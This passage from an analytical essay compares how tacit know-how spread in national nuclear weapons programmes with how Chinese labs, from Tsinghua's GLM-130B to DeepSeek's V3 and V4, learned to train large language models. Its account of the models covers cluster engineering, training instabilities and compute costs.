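Later programmes should have been much quicker than the American one if documents contained everything a builder needs, while those without personal contact should have failed if know-how passed only through people. The table gives MacKenzie's approximate dates for the five best-documented programmes.

| Country | Start | First atomic test | Years | Significant contact with an earlier successful team | Began by copying a design |
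|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | No | No |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | No | Yes |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | No | No evidence of it |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | 9 | No | No |

Three countries built a nuclear bomb without significant contact with anyone who had already built one, and all three succeeded on their first test. The Soviet team had a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs, but nobody who had worked on it. Britain had Fuchs himself, until his arrest in 1950, and more than twenty other people who had been at Los Alamos, yet it took a year longer than the Soviet Union.

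Neither documents nor experienced people saved the Soviet Union and Britain as much work as they had hoped. Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design team, said his scientists and engineers still had to do all the same calculations and experiments. The British could list the bomb's parts from memory, but none of them knew how to make a crucible that would withstand molten plutonium. Their explosive charges shrank unevenly in the moulds, and they filled the gaps with adhesive tape. They had planned a research establishment of fewer than 400 people for both reactors and weapons, but by the start of 1952 the programme employed more than 5,000, not counting industrial workers. According to American officials, Pakistan later received a proven design from China and still needed several years to master it.

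The number of years is only a rough guide to how hard the design is, because each country also had to produce its own plutonium or enriched uranium, and some programs had more money and higher priority than others. British weapons designers had to compete with other parts of the state for skilled staff. MacKenzie therefore declines to estimate how long the design alone takes.

MacKenzie argues that there is no reason in principle why re-creating tacit knowledge should be easier than creating it. In practice, the United States took seven years to get from its first atomic test to its first hydrogen bomb, while the Soviet Union took four, Britain five and China three. Only France took longer, at eight years. MacKenzie suggests that tacit knowledge may matter more for the first bomb than for the next step. He also accepts that a newcomer can bring skills from civilian nuclear power or other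 military work, and might find a simpler design. The uninvention thesis is therefore much weaker than its name implies. Some skills could be lost, but a state with related industries would not start from nothing.

### The value of knowing that it can be done

All the later programmes had proof that a bomb would work, which the Americans had lacked in 1942. The Soviet Union ran a modest research effort during the war and moved to an all-out programme in 1945, after the American bombs and partly because it felt threatened by them. Many people in France thought only a superpower could build a bomb, until Britain's test in 1952 weakened that belief. Two years later, the French government committed itself to building one.

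Proof that something works can also narrow the search. The American government disclosed in its official 1945 history that both plutonium and uranium-235 were suitable for a bomb. The Soviet team could therefore concentrate on plutonium first, instead of paying to develop both equally fast in case one failed.

It also helps to know how hard the task is. Someone who expects to learn to ride a bicycle in a minute may give up after a few falls and conclude that nobody can ride one. Collins proposed that scientists report how many attempts their first success took and how many they still need to repeat it. Meta's public logbook for OPT-175B gave later AI teams similar information. A team whose run diverges several times can see that this also happened in a run that finished.

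### Replies to the case for tacit knowledge

In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, a CIA journal article that gives his own views, Michael Aaron Dennis accepts that tacit knowledge matters but denies that lacking it can stop a determined state. He calls tacit knowledge a "show slower", because a programme without it is likely to fail more often at first, cost more and take longer. His view fits the record better than the claim that know-how passes only through people.

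One of his examples is weaker than it looks. Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, could read everything that Los Alamos had written, yet its first two bombs failed badly in 1953. One did not knock down the tower that held it. But Livermore had chosen a different material for the core, so these failures are little evidence of whether it could have reproduced a Los Alamos design from the documents.

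Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes the Nth Country Experiment, in which Livermore asked three young physicists with no knowledge of nuclear weapons to design one from unclassified sources. They produced a design, which is evidence that a designer doesn't have to learn from another designer. But they did not have to cast explosives or handle plutonium, the kind of work that gave Britain and the Soviet Union much trouble.

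A skill can also stop being scarce when a machine replaces it. Dennis recalls that the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA, once depended on a technician with "golden hands" in each laboratory. Manufacturers later turned it into a machine that any laboratory can buy. Iraq's nuclear weapons programme, which began in the mid-1970s, instead had to make separate purchases work together. It acquired furnaces, presses, high-speed cameras and relevant computer programs, but had no bomb by 1991. MacKenzie reports a shortage of skilled staff, although Israel had also bombed the reactor that might have supplied Iraq's plutonium.

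### How far these cases apply to model training

Software is much easier to copy than a laser. One British group built what it thought was an exact replica of a working laser, could not get it to work and gave up. An AI lab that downloads a training program gets an exact copy, though the program may behave differently on a cluster with other chips or a slower network. Logs can also be copied exactly, but a reader has to work out which of the recorded events mattered.

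Small training trials are cheap and quick, which should make rediscovery easier, but the TEA laser was also cheap and people failed to build it from papers. The more important difference is how much people can learn from a failure. A laser that does not work gives few clues about the reason, while a training team can watch the loss at every step and repeat the same stretch from a saved copy with one thing changed. Weapons designers could measure far less, because the explosion destroyed nearby instruments and a bomb with sensors inside it would not have worked. As a result, several theories could fit the same test.

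The largest training runs are more like weapons tests, because some faults appear only at full scale and a lab can afford few runs of that size. Experienced people therefore have to judge how far to trust the small trials. That judgment is probably the part of training know-how that a new team would find hardest to develop alone, and where hiring someone experienced would save the most.

Contact is harder to rule out in AI than in the weapons programmes, whose governments tried to stop staff from moving between countries. AI researchers publish, change employers and meet at conferences. A lab can also query a rival's model, which matters when judging how Chinese labs reproduced reasoning models. A Chinese success is therefore rarely as clear a case of rediscovery as the French bomb.

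Delay also matters more in AI. China took nine years to build its bomb and still gained a nuclear deterrent, but a language model nine years behind the leaders would be of little use. A lab that has to reinvent everything may master each method only after the leaders have moved on, unless open software lets it skip some of the work.

Failed runs in a Chinese lab's history would show that it did a good deal of its own engineering, but not that it worked without help. The British had help from people who had been at Los Alamos and still had to solve many of the same problems again.

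## What did the first large Chinese models show?

In 2021, Chinese organisations announced four language models with more parameters than GPT-3, the first eleven months after OpenAI's paper. These models are good evidence that Chinese engineers could already run a thousand or more chips together, but much weaker evidence that they could train a good model. A smaller model that Tsinghua University finished in July 2022 is more informative, because its team published a record of what went wrong.

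### Four models larger than GPT-3

The first large Chinese model was PanGu-α, from Huawei and the state-backed Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen. *PanGu-α* (Zeng, Ren and colleagues, 2021) describes a model of 207 billion parameters, trained on 2,048 of Huawei's Ascend 910 chips with Huawei's own software, MindSpore. The team divided the model's 64 layers into 16 groups, then split the work within each layer eight ways by parameters and sixteen ways by data (16 × 8 × 16 = 2,048). MindSpore automatically identified where the chips had to exchange data and added those steps. Partway through training, the team moved half the chips to other experiments. Huawei later trained further Pangu models on its own chips.

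In June, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a government-sponsored laboratory, followed with Wu Dao 2.0, which had 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as GPT-3.

In October, the server maker Inspur presented Yuan 1.0, with 246 billion parameters. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Yuan 1.0*, report that their 2,128 GPUs ran steadily at 45% of peak speed. They chose the shape of the model to suit the cluster. When engineers spread a model's layers over several groups of chips, each group spends part of every batch waiting for results from the others. With p groups and a batch cut into m pieces, the idle time as a share of the working time is

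(p − 1)/m

Yuan used 38 groups and 480 pieces, which puts the waiting at 37/480, or 7.7%. More layers would have meant more groups and more waiting, so Inspur made the layers wider instead.

Baidu's ERNIE 3.0 Titan, a joint project with Peng Cheng Laboratory, had 260 billion parameters. *ERNIE 3.0 Titan* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes training the model on Nvidia V100 chips at Baidu and Ascend chips at Peng Cheng. The Ascend chips took longer than Nvidia's to start small operations, so a division of layers that suited one cluster left the other unbalanced. After the engineers changed the division, the Ascend cluster did more than twice the work with 22% more chips. Baidu's software also replaced faulty machines automatically, while Meta's staff were still restarting OPT's training by hand after some failures.

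All of this took skill in running clusters, and two of the four projects used chips for which little outside advice existed. But running a cluster fast doesn't ensure that the model learns much.

### Why a high parameter count proves less than it seems to

A model with more parameters can store more, but only if it sees enough text to set them well. In March 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published a formula for the loss that a model should reach with N parameters and D tokens:

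loss ≈ 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28

The first term is error that no model can remove. The second shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the model is trained on more text. For GPT-3, the second term is 0.06 and the third is 0.25, so adding parameters could remove very little of its remaining error, while adding text could remove much more.

The table applies the formula to GPT-3 and three of the Chinese models. Compute is estimated using the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token. The predicted losses are rough, because Hoffmann's team fitted the formula to its own models and text.

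| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Compute (FLOP) | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 3.2 × 10^23 | 2.00 |
| PanGu-α | 207 billion | about 43 billion | 0.2 | 5.2 × 10^22 | 2.18 |
| Yuan 1.0 | 246 billion | 180 billion | 0.7 | 2.7 × 10^23 | 2.03 |
| GLM-130B | 130 billion | 400 billion | 3.1 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 1.99 |

On these figures, PanGu-α had more parameters than GPT-3 but was trained with about a sixth of the compute. A model a tenth of the size, trained on ten times as much text, would have used the same compute and had a predicted loss of 2.04.

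The token count for PanGu-α is uncertain. It comes from Wu and colleagues, who put the model's compute at 796 petaFLOP-days (one petaFLOP-day is 8.64 × 10^19 operations). The schedule of steps and batch sizes that PanGu-α's developers published would give about 409 billion tokens, nearly ten times as many, but it may describe the planned run rather than the part they completed. The developers called the model under-trained because its loss was still falling when they stopped. They tested only the two smaller versions, with 2.6 and 13 billion parameters, on their main set of language tasks. For the largest, they gave writing samples and its perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts the next token. Its perplexity was 15.6, compared with 17.7 for the 13-billion version, which is a modest gain for 16 times as many parameters.

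Inspur's comparison with GPT-3 makes Yuan look better than it was. It lists 4,095 petaFLOP-days of training compute for Yuan and 3,640 for GPT-3, but Yuan's figure counts eight operations per parameter per token because the chips discarded intermediate results to save memory and had to recalculate them. Without this recalculation, which doesn't improve the model, Yuan's total is about 3,070, or 16% less than GPT-3's. Inspur also reported a lower training loss than GPT-3's, 1.64 against 1.73, but losses aren't comparable when they are measured on different texts split into different tokens.

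Sun and colleagues report that ERNIE 3.0 Titan beat earlier models on 68 datasets, but they warn that all the results came from an "insufficiently pre-trained model" that was still in training. Baidu had announced the model's size before it finished training it.

The parameter count is even less informative for Wu Dao 2.0. Zeng, Liu and colleagues, some of whom had worked on Wu Dao, describe the model in *GLM-130B* (2022) as a mixture of 480 experts, so only a small part of its 1.75 trillion parameters would have been active for any token. Chinese engineers knew that such totals could mislead. Sun and colleagues wrote in 2021 that, as far as they knew, models of this kind had not yet beaten ordinary dense ones, which use all their parameters for every token.

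### How Tsinghua trained GLM-130B

The GLM-130B project began in December 2021 at a brainstorming meeting of Tsinghua's Knowledge Engineering Group. The group wanted to build a dense model in Chinese and English that was at least as good as GPT-3 and that anyone could download. It chose 130 billion parameters because a model of that size would just fit on one server with eight A100 chips.

The team got a few GPUs for testing in January 2022 and soon concluded that it had badly underestimated the task. A model of more than 100 billion parameters behaved quite differently from one of 10 billion. More than 30 trial runs at full size failed before the team found a version that worked. Its published log lists the main problems month by month, and most have nothing to do with the theory of language models:

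- In January, random hardware failures were so frequent that the team began testing the machines before every run.
- In March, runs did not resume properly from saved copies, because the program that fed in the text had not recorded its place. On another cluster, jobs would not start on more than 2,000 nodes until the engineers changed network settings in Linux.
- In April, a run diverged after a week. Different groups of layers had been drawing their text in different orders, so the model was learning to predict one passage from another.

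The April fault is a good example of what is missing from a paper. Readers of a method section would learn that the engineers split the layers into groups and shuffled the data, but this was also true of the broken run.

The team was still short of chips in March and tested its code on whatever partners would lend, including Ascend and two other Chinese makes. On 26 April, the start-up Zhipu AI offered 96 servers with 768 A100s for 60 days. The run lasted from 6 May to 3 July and covered 400 billion tokens, about half in each language. Its compute, estimated by the six-operation rule, almost exactly matched GPT-3's.

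The engineers split the model four ways within each layer and eight ways by groups of layers, and ran 24 copies. They reported a utilisation of 32.5%, or 43.3% counting repeated calculations. If Inspur's 45% for Yuan also counts repeated calculations, it would be about 34% without them. At 32.5% utilisation, 768 chips need about 46 days for this much compute, so the GLM-130B cluster seems to have done useful work for roughly 80% of its 58 days. That is better than the 52–59% Lockwood estimated for OPT-175B, which ran on more chips a few months earlier, although the two estimates rest on different data.

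The team planned for 5% of the tokens in the final run to come from tasks with written instructions, but it loaded some of the wrong datasets. It noticed only after more than 20,000 steps, almost halfway through, then switched to the right datasets and continued the run.

### Loss spikes and the embedding layer

Loss spikes were the hardest problem, and Zeng and colleagues at Tsinghua spent months on them. They traced part of the trouble to their use of float16, a number format that cannot hold values above about 65,000. In large models, some intermediate values grew past that limit. The bfloat16 format would have avoided this, but it took about 15% more memory in their tests and did not work on older chips such as the V100. They wanted others to be able to run the model on cheap hardware, so they kept float16 and did the most fragile calculation in 32 bits.

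Another cause was that each layer adds its output to a running total, which can become very large in a deep model. After several standard remedies had failed, the team tried DeepNorm, a method Microsoft researchers had just published. DeepNorm multiplies the running total by √(2 × number of layers) before each addition, then rescales the result. With GLM-130B's 70 layers, the multiplier is about 12, so one layer can change the total only a little.

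Even then, some spikes remained. The engineers noticed that the gradients jumped in size a few steps before each collapse, usually starting in the embedding layer. This layer is the table that turns each token into a list of numbers for the other layers to process. Early in training, its gradients were often hundreds or thousands of times larger than those in other layers. Engineers had handled a similar problem in image models by freezing the first layer, but a language model has to learn its embeddings.

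The team's solution was to let the embeddings learn from only a tenth of their gradient. In the code, this takes one line:

embedding = 0.1 × embedding + 0.9 × (fixed copy of embedding)

The two parts add up to the original numbers, so the model's predictions don't change. But the software treats the copy as a constant when it calculates the gradients, so corrections reach the table only through the first part. This removed most of the spikes while barely slowing training. Training still diverged three times late in the final run, and shrinking the gradient further helped then too. Lowering the learning rate or skipping a noisy batch worked only sometimes, according to the log.

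GLM-130B was probably the first Chinese model to match GPT-3 in a way that outsiders could check. By its developers' own measurements, it scored 0.9 percentage points above GPT-3 on a broad test of English knowledge and 5 points above it at predicting the last word of a passage. They also found that it beat ERNIE 3.0 Titan, a model twice its size, by a wide margin on Chinese tests. GLM-130B's training on instructions may have helped it with tests in a similar format. By then GPT-3 was more than two years old, and Google had finished a model four times the size of GLM-130B.

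### Was GLM-130B's know-how indigenous?

The first of the three tests is whether the know-how was missing from public sources. When the GLM-130B team surveyed earlier models in December 2021, it found little about how developers had trained them or what problems had come up. Meta released OPT's paper and logbook in May 2022, the month the GLM-130B run started, so the team did most of its debugging without the best public account of the same problems.

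Many of its methods were already public, however. DeepNorm came from Microsoft, and the formula for dividing layers among chips came from published work at Google and elsewhere. The gradient shrink had appeared in 2021 in CogView, an image generator from Tsinghua whose lead developer also worked on GLM-130B. In their April trials, the engineers found that it had almost the same effect as embedding norm, a published remedy that the BLOOM team used. They preferred the gradient shrink because embedding norm seemed to make a model worse at unfamiliar tasks. Other researchers had already discovered that embeddings cause instability, but the engineers found a remedy with fewer apparent drawbacks and showed that it worked at 130 billion parameters.

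The paper lists students as the project's leaders and credits them with most of the training work. All the contributors were at Tsinghua or Zhipu AI. The students are therefore unlikely to have already trained a model of this size at an American lab, although some of their advisers may have had contacts there.

There is little evidence that later labs adopted GLM-130B's remedies. Meta stabilised Llama 3 by other means, and labs that use bfloat16 have less need of them. However, the Tsinghua engineers removed one layer from each end of the model to balance the load across groups of chips, and Meta did the same with Llama 3 two years later. Meta may have borrowed the idea, but any team that measures the imbalance could easily think of it independently.

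A better example of Chinese know-how that spread abroad is rotary position embedding, a way of encoding each token's position in a text. Jianlin Su and colleagues in China published it in 2021, and GLM-130B, Google's PaLM and Meta's Llama models all used it. But it is part of a model's design, which anyone can copy from a paper, and it does not help a team keep a cluster running.

GLM-130B therefore only partly passes the tests. Its team took the general methods from public sources, many of them foreign, and worked out for itself how to make them work together.

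### Open code and borrowed chips

The most important public sources were probably programs. Nvidia first released Megatron-LM, the code that Meta used for OPT, in September 2019. In April 2021, its engineers published a paper and code showing how to combine the main ways of splitting a model across thousands of chips. OpenAI had not released the software behind GPT-3, so Nvidia's engineers had to work this out again, but nobody else had to after they published. Microsoft's DeepSpeed added ways to save memory and keep groups of chips busy. The teams behind BLOOM and several other models used both programs.

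The GLM-130B team also used both, and spent part of January and February debugging the latest versions. In April, it traced abnormal memory use to names hard-coded in DeepSpeed, which made the software ignore any new functions the team added. The programs gave Tsinghua a working method for splitting the model, but the engineers had to understand the code well enough to repair it.

Huawei and Baidu relied less on American code. They wrote their own training software, partly because foreign programs did not run on Ascend chips, but they often used public ideas. Baidu's engineers say they based one of their memory-saving methods on ZeRO, the technique behind DeepSpeed. Being able to rewrite a method for different chips shows that a company understands it, even if others invented it.

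For teams trying to match GPT-3 in these years, the greatest obstacle was probably a lack of chips, followed by a lack of engineering experience. The Tsinghua team listed the shortage of computing resources as its first challenge, since no organisation wanted to sponsor a model and then give it away. Teams outside China also struggled to get computing power. EleutherAI, a volunteer group trying to reproduce GPT-3, received free chips from a cloud company but still only reached 20 billion parameters. BLOOM depended on a French public supercomputer. In China, government-sponsored laboratories such as Peng Cheng and the Beijing Academy supplied money and computing power, according to a 2023 survey of the country's language models by Jeffrey Ding and Jenny Xiao.

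The two obstacles were hard to separate. If Zhipu AI had offered its 768 chips in January, the team would have wasted most of the 60 days on faults that it had not yet found. It learned to use the large cluster by failing on smaller and borrowed ones, which also took computing power. The public cases, like the dataset that Mertens and colleagues analysed, leave out teams whose runs failed, so they may understate how much experience mattered.

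### What the sceptics predicted

Many Western observers doubted in 2023 that Chinese labs would matter much. Helen Toner, Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding made the most careful case for this view in *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess*, published in Foreign Affairs that June. They argued that Chinese language models trailed American ones and depended heavily on research published abroad. They disputed the claim that regulating American AI companies would hand the lead to China.

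Others went further. Connor Leahy, a co-founder of EleutherAI who now campaigns for limits on AI development, said on a podcast that there was "no appreciable risk" from non-Western countries. *Why Were We Wrong About China and AI?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, later collected this remark and similar ones, including a claim that China had neither the resources nor the desire to compete with the United States to build artificial general intelligence. The post accused people of having been confidently wrong in the same direction and not admitting it.

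Leahy replied in the comments that only American companies had been driving the race when he spoke, and that others had joined it in the two years since. He compared himself to someone who says in 2006 that there is no recession and is told two years later that he was wrong. His defence is partly fair, because he had described the present. But a statement about risk is also about what might happen next, and anyone who relied on his in 2023 would have been unprepared for DeepSeek.

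Other commenters defended narrower predictions. One writer quoted in the post said that DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models were impressive but had not surpassed the best American ones, except perhaps in performance for the cost. Another thought that everyone had expected China to follow fast, and that its shortage of computing power was real. One commenter in the thread made the opposite mistake to the sceptics, arguing that China had never been behind because Wu Dao had the most parameters when ChatGPT came out.

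The forecasts about capacity and interest were wrong. Chinese labs did compete, and within two years of Leahy's remark they had produced models that American companies had to take seriously. The claims about dependence have held up better, at least for the models of 2021 and 2022. Yuan and GLM-130B followed GPT-3's example and ran on foreign chips, and the GLM-130B team built on American code. PanGu-α ran on Chinese chips, but its developers also set out to make a Chinese counterpart to GPT-3.

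The sceptics were wrong to treat this dependence as a lasting limit. A student-led team with borrowed machines went from its first failed trial to a model on a par with GPT-3 in about six months. It also published its log, so the next Chinese lab could start with a list of faults to look for.

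## How did DeepSeek learn to pre-train large models?

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company that grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer, learned to pre-train large models over several years, through projects that each built on the last. It took most of the basic methods from public research, much of it foreign, and worked out for itself how to run them fast on the chips it had. Nearly all the evidence for this comes from the company's own papers, which give a lot of detail about what worked and much less about what failed.

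### The Fire-Flyer cluster

DeepSeek's experience with large clusters began before the company existed. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (An, Bi et al., 2024) describes Fire-Flyer 2, a cluster of 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips that High-Flyer built in 2021 after experiments on an earlier cluster. Most popular models then had fewer than a billion parameters, so the engineers chose a cheaper version of the A100 that plugs into a standard slot. Each server had eight chips and one network card, compared with nine cards in Nvidia's own eight-chip server. By the team's figures, each server ran at 83% of the speed of Nvidia's for 60% of the price, and the network needed 122 switches instead of 1,320.

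The cheaper hardware made more work for the programmers. During training, the chips constantly add up their gradients, and Nvidia's standard software did this at only 1.6–4.8 gigabytes a second on the new servers. The team consulted engineers at Nvidia and at AMD, which made the servers' main processors, and found that those processors lacked a feature that speeds up transfers between the chips and the network card. It then wrote its own software, HFReduce, which does the adding on the main processors and reached 6.3–8.1 gigabytes a second. The team therefore did get some know-how from outside, though from suppliers rather than a rival laboratory.

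Several dozen in-house developers also wrote a storage system and a scheduler for the cluster. Their software saved a copy of each model about every five minutes, tested every server once a week and removed the faulty ones. Like the engineers at Meta, they ran into silent errors, which are chip mistakes that the built-in checks miss. These errors made gradients spike and losses explode, and they kept some models from ever converging.

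When language models became popular, the team added fast links between pairs of chips. An and colleagues later tested a 16-billion-parameter model and found that increasing the number of chips from 40 to 640 made each training step 12 times faster, compared with 16 times for perfect scaling.

### From DeepSeek LLM to V4

DeepSeek LLM, the company's first large language model, closely followed the public design of Meta's Llama. But DeepSeek ran its own scaling experiments, partly because OpenAI's and DeepMind's published scaling laws differed on how to divide extra compute between parameters and text. Its engineers fitted curves for the best learning rate and batch size. They also found that with higher-quality text, a larger share of extra compute should go to parameters, which might explain why the published laws differed.

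V2 changed both main parts of each layer, using a compressed form of attention memory and a mixture of many small experts, which DeepSeek had already tried in the 16-billion-parameter model. V3 kept these and added training with 8-bit numbers, a new way of balancing the experts, and training to predict two tokens ahead, an idea the engineers credit to Gloeckle and colleagues (2024). V4 came out in late April 2026, when LMSYS (2026), a group that develops software for running models, announced same-day support for it. V4's two versions, the larger V4-Pro and the smaller V4-Flash, keep V3's type of experts but have a different attention design, optimiser and way of connecting layers.

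The table estimates compute with the usual rule of six operations per active parameter per token.

| Model | Released | Parameters | Active per token | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Compared with the previous model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek LLM | November 2023 | 67 billion | 67 billion | 2 trillion | 8.0 × 10^23 | – |
| V2 | May 2024 | 236 billion | 21 billion | 8.1 trillion | 1.0 × 10^24 | 1.3 times |
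| V3 | December 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3.2 times |
| V4-Pro | April 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 | 3.0 times |

DeepSeek's training compute grew about twelvefold in two and a half years, but no single step was much more than threefold, so each model also served as a large trial for the next. According to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), the engineers also tested each method extensively on small models and tuned it briefly on a large one before putting everything into a single full run.

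### Compressed attention memory

In each layer's attention step, a token draws information from earlier tokens. The model computes two lists of numbers for every token: a key, which is used to determine how relevant the token is to later ones, and a value, which holds the information they draw from it. Many units called heads do this in parallel. While writing text, the model stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them, and in a long conversation they fill the chip's memory.

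V3 has 128 heads, each with a key and a value of 128 numbers. Storing them all would take 128 × 128 × 2 = 32,768 numbers per token in every layer. DeepSeek's method stores far fewer:

1. A table of numbers learned in training shrinks the token's description from 7,168 numbers to 512.
2. The chip stores only these 512, plus 64 that record the token's position by rotary position embedding.
3. When a later token needs the keys and values, other learned tables expand the 512 numbers to recreate them for all the heads.

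At two bytes per number, V3's 61 layers need (512 + 64) × 61 × 2 = 70,272 bytes per token. Zhao and colleagues report the same figure and compare it with 516,000 bytes for the largest Llama 3 model, which saves memory differently, by sharing keys and values among heads. For a text of 100,000 tokens, V3 would need 7 gigabytes and Llama 3 would need 52.

This did little to make pre-training cheaper, because the saving comes when a model generates text, either for users or during reinforcement learning.

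### Balancing the experts

Each mixture-of-experts layer in V3 has one expert that processes every token and 256 others, of which eight process any given token. A small part of the layer, the router, scores the 256 experts for each token and picks the eight that score highest. Without any correction, the router picks some experts more often than others. Those experts then get more training, which leads the router to pick them even more often. The chips that hold them become overloaded while other chips are underused.

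Earlier teams had tried to spread tokens evenly among the experts by adding a penalty for imbalance to the loss. But a penalty strong enough to balance the experts can make the model worse at predicting text. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a simpler method. Each expert has a bias, a number the software adds to the expert's score when choosing eight experts for a token. After every step, the bias falls by 0.001 if the expert had too many tokens and rises by 0.001 if it had too few.

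Suppose a token's scores are 0.62 for a busy expert and 0.60 for an idle one, and the model can choose only one of them. After 11 steps the adjusted scores are 0.609 and 0.611, so the model chooses the idle expert. The adjustment affects only this choice. The model still weights the chosen expert's output by its original score, so the adjustment interferes less with learning. DeepSeek also kept a very small penalty to prevent extreme imbalance within a single text.

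### Training with 8-bit numbers

An 8-bit number takes half the memory of a 16-bit one, and in theory the chips can multiply such numbers twice as fast. But the format that DeepSeek used keeps only four significant binary digits, so it can represent 16 and 18 but not 17. It also covers a narrow range. Engineers usually deal with this by scaling a whole table of numbers so that the largest just fits. But if one entry is a million times larger than the rest, the others round to zero.

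DeepSeek's engineers scaled the numbers in small groups so that an extreme value would reduce precision only within its own group. Each group held 128 of the values passing through the model or a 128-by-128 block of parameters.

The engineers also found that the fast units on Nvidia's chips kept only about 14 bits when summing 8-bit products. In a test with sums of 4,096 products, the error reached nearly 2%. They therefore moved the subtotal to another part of the chip after every 128 products and continued the sum there in 32 bits. They left the calculations most sensitive to rounding, including attention and the router, in 16 or 32 bits. In trials on two smaller models, the loss stayed within 0.25% of the loss with 16-bit training.

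Nvidia's software had supported 8-bit training for some time, but according to Zhao and colleagues, no large open model had used it before V3. Closed labs may have used it without saying so. Other researchers had published a format with similar scaling in small groups in 2023, and Nvidia had announced support for it in its next chips. DeepSeek's contribution was to make this scaling work in a run of V3's size on chips that did not support it.

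### Overlapping communication with calculation

V3 spreads the experts in each layer over 64 chips in eight servers. Every token has to travel to the chips that hold its experts, and the results have to travel back. This communication took about as long as the calculation, so chips that did one after the other would have spent about half their time waiting.

DeepSeek's solution, DualPipe, has each chip work on two batches at once. One goes forward through the layers to make predictions, and the other goes back through them to compute the gradients. DualPipe splits the work on both into small pieces and schedules them so that data for one batch moves between chips while each chip calculates for the other. The engineers set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing units to move the data, and wrote some of the instructions in a low-level language for Nvidia chips. On the simplest arithmetic, giving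 up 15% of the units to avoid waiting half the time would make the chips about 1.7 times as fast.

DualPipe extended other researchers' work on reducing the time that chips wait for each other. It requires each chip to hold two copies of its share of the parameters. DeepSeek had enough memory for this because it had already spread the experts over so many chips.

### Which methods answered the export limits?

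DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made to comply with American export rules. Nvidia cut the speed of the links between chips in the same server from 900 to 400 gigabytes a second, but it didn't reduce the chips' calculating speed, except for a kind of high-precision arithmetic that language models don't need. Only some of DeepSeek's methods address the slower data exchange.

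| Method | Was it an answer to the H800's slow links? |
|---|---|
| Not splitting single layers across chips | Yes, because such chips exchange data constantly |
| Sending each token to at most four servers | Partly, because it relies on the links inside a server still being faster than the network |
| DualPipe | Partly, because traffic between servers would also slow a cluster of H100s |
| 8-bit numbers | Partly, because they halve the traffic to the experts, but they also speed up any recent Nvidia chip |
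| Balancing the experts | No |
| Compressed attention memory | No |

The four-server rule is an example of fitting a model to its hardware. The links inside a server were about four times as fast as the network between servers. If a token's eight experts were in eight servers, it had to cross the network eight times. DeepSeek made the router choose experts in at most four servers, which halved that traffic. A token crossed the network once to each server, and the faster links inside carried it to the chips that held its experts.

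By V4, DeepSeek had dropped the four-server rule and redesigned how it split the model. It also wrote new software to overlap communication with calculation, and tested it on Huawei's Ascend chips as well as Nvidia's.

The rules also affected the size of the cluster. Zhao and colleagues designed a network that could hold 16,384 chips but connected just over 2,000, and they attribute the gap to "policy and regulatory constraints". DeepSeek has an interest in blaming regulation, but the network's unused capacity suggests that the company wanted more chips than it had.

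### What the V3 run cost

DeepSeek reported that V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours to train, which would cost $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, not counting earlier research and trials. Pre-training took 2.664 million of those hours, training the model to handle longer texts took 119,000, and post-training took 5,000.

The same figures show how well the engineers used the chips:

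compute = 6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

time = 2.664 million hours × 3,600 ≈ 9.6 × 10^9 chip-seconds

speed = compute ÷ time ≈ 3.4 × 10^14 operations per chip per second

The H800's peak speed for 16-bit numbers is roughly 10^15 operations per second, the same as the H100's, so utilisation was about 34%. The rule of six leaves out the operations attention uses to compare tokens with each other. Zhao and colleagues include these and count 250 billion operations per token, which raises utilisation to 39%. Meta reported 41% for Llama 3.

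DeepSeek therefore got almost as much useful calculation from each chip as Meta did, although its chips had slower links and a mixture of experts is harder to run. But DeepSeek used 8-bit arithmetic, which probably made up for much of the speed that V3 lost in other ways. Measured against the chips' 8-bit peak, which is twice their 16-bit peak, utilisation was below 20%.

V3's run was cheap mainly because the model's design requires so little calculation per token. The largest Llama 3 model needs 2,448 billion operations for each token, almost ten times as many as V3, and Meta trained it on slightly more text. V3 was the better model in DeepSeek's own tests. Clever use of the H800 also helped by keeping the mixture of experts from leaving chips idle.

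### V3's stable run and V4's unstable one

DeepSeek's engineers described V3's training as "remarkably stable". They reported no irrecoverable loss spikes and never had to return to an earlier checkpoint, though there may have been spikes that resolved on their own.

Other teams have made claims that are easier to check. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), on another mixture-of-experts model, plots the loss at every step without smoothing and shows a single spike. *K2-Horizon* (2026), on a family of open models, applies the same test to all its runs, counting every point where the loss was abnormally high by a fixed standard compared with its recent history. It finds that spikes continued until late in training.

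V4's training was much less stable than V3's. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that restoring a saved checkpoint helped only temporarily, because the loss spikes returned. The engineers traced the spikes to extreme values in the expert layers, which the router seemed to make worse, and found two remedies.

The simpler remedy is to cap the numbers that each expert multiplies in pairs, because two large numbers can produce a huge one. The engineers kept one number in each pair between −10 and 10 and capped the other at 10, so no product could be larger than about 100. They credit this method to OpenAI, which published it in 2025.

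Their other remedy was anticipatory routing. Normally the latest parameters determine both which experts handle a token and what those experts calculate. The V4 team kept the latest parameters for the calculation but chose the experts with a slightly older copy, which stopped routing and extreme values from reinforcing each other. Training took about 20% longer in this mode, so the software used it only after detecting a spike. It then rewound training a short way, switched on anticipatory routing for a while and returned to normal.

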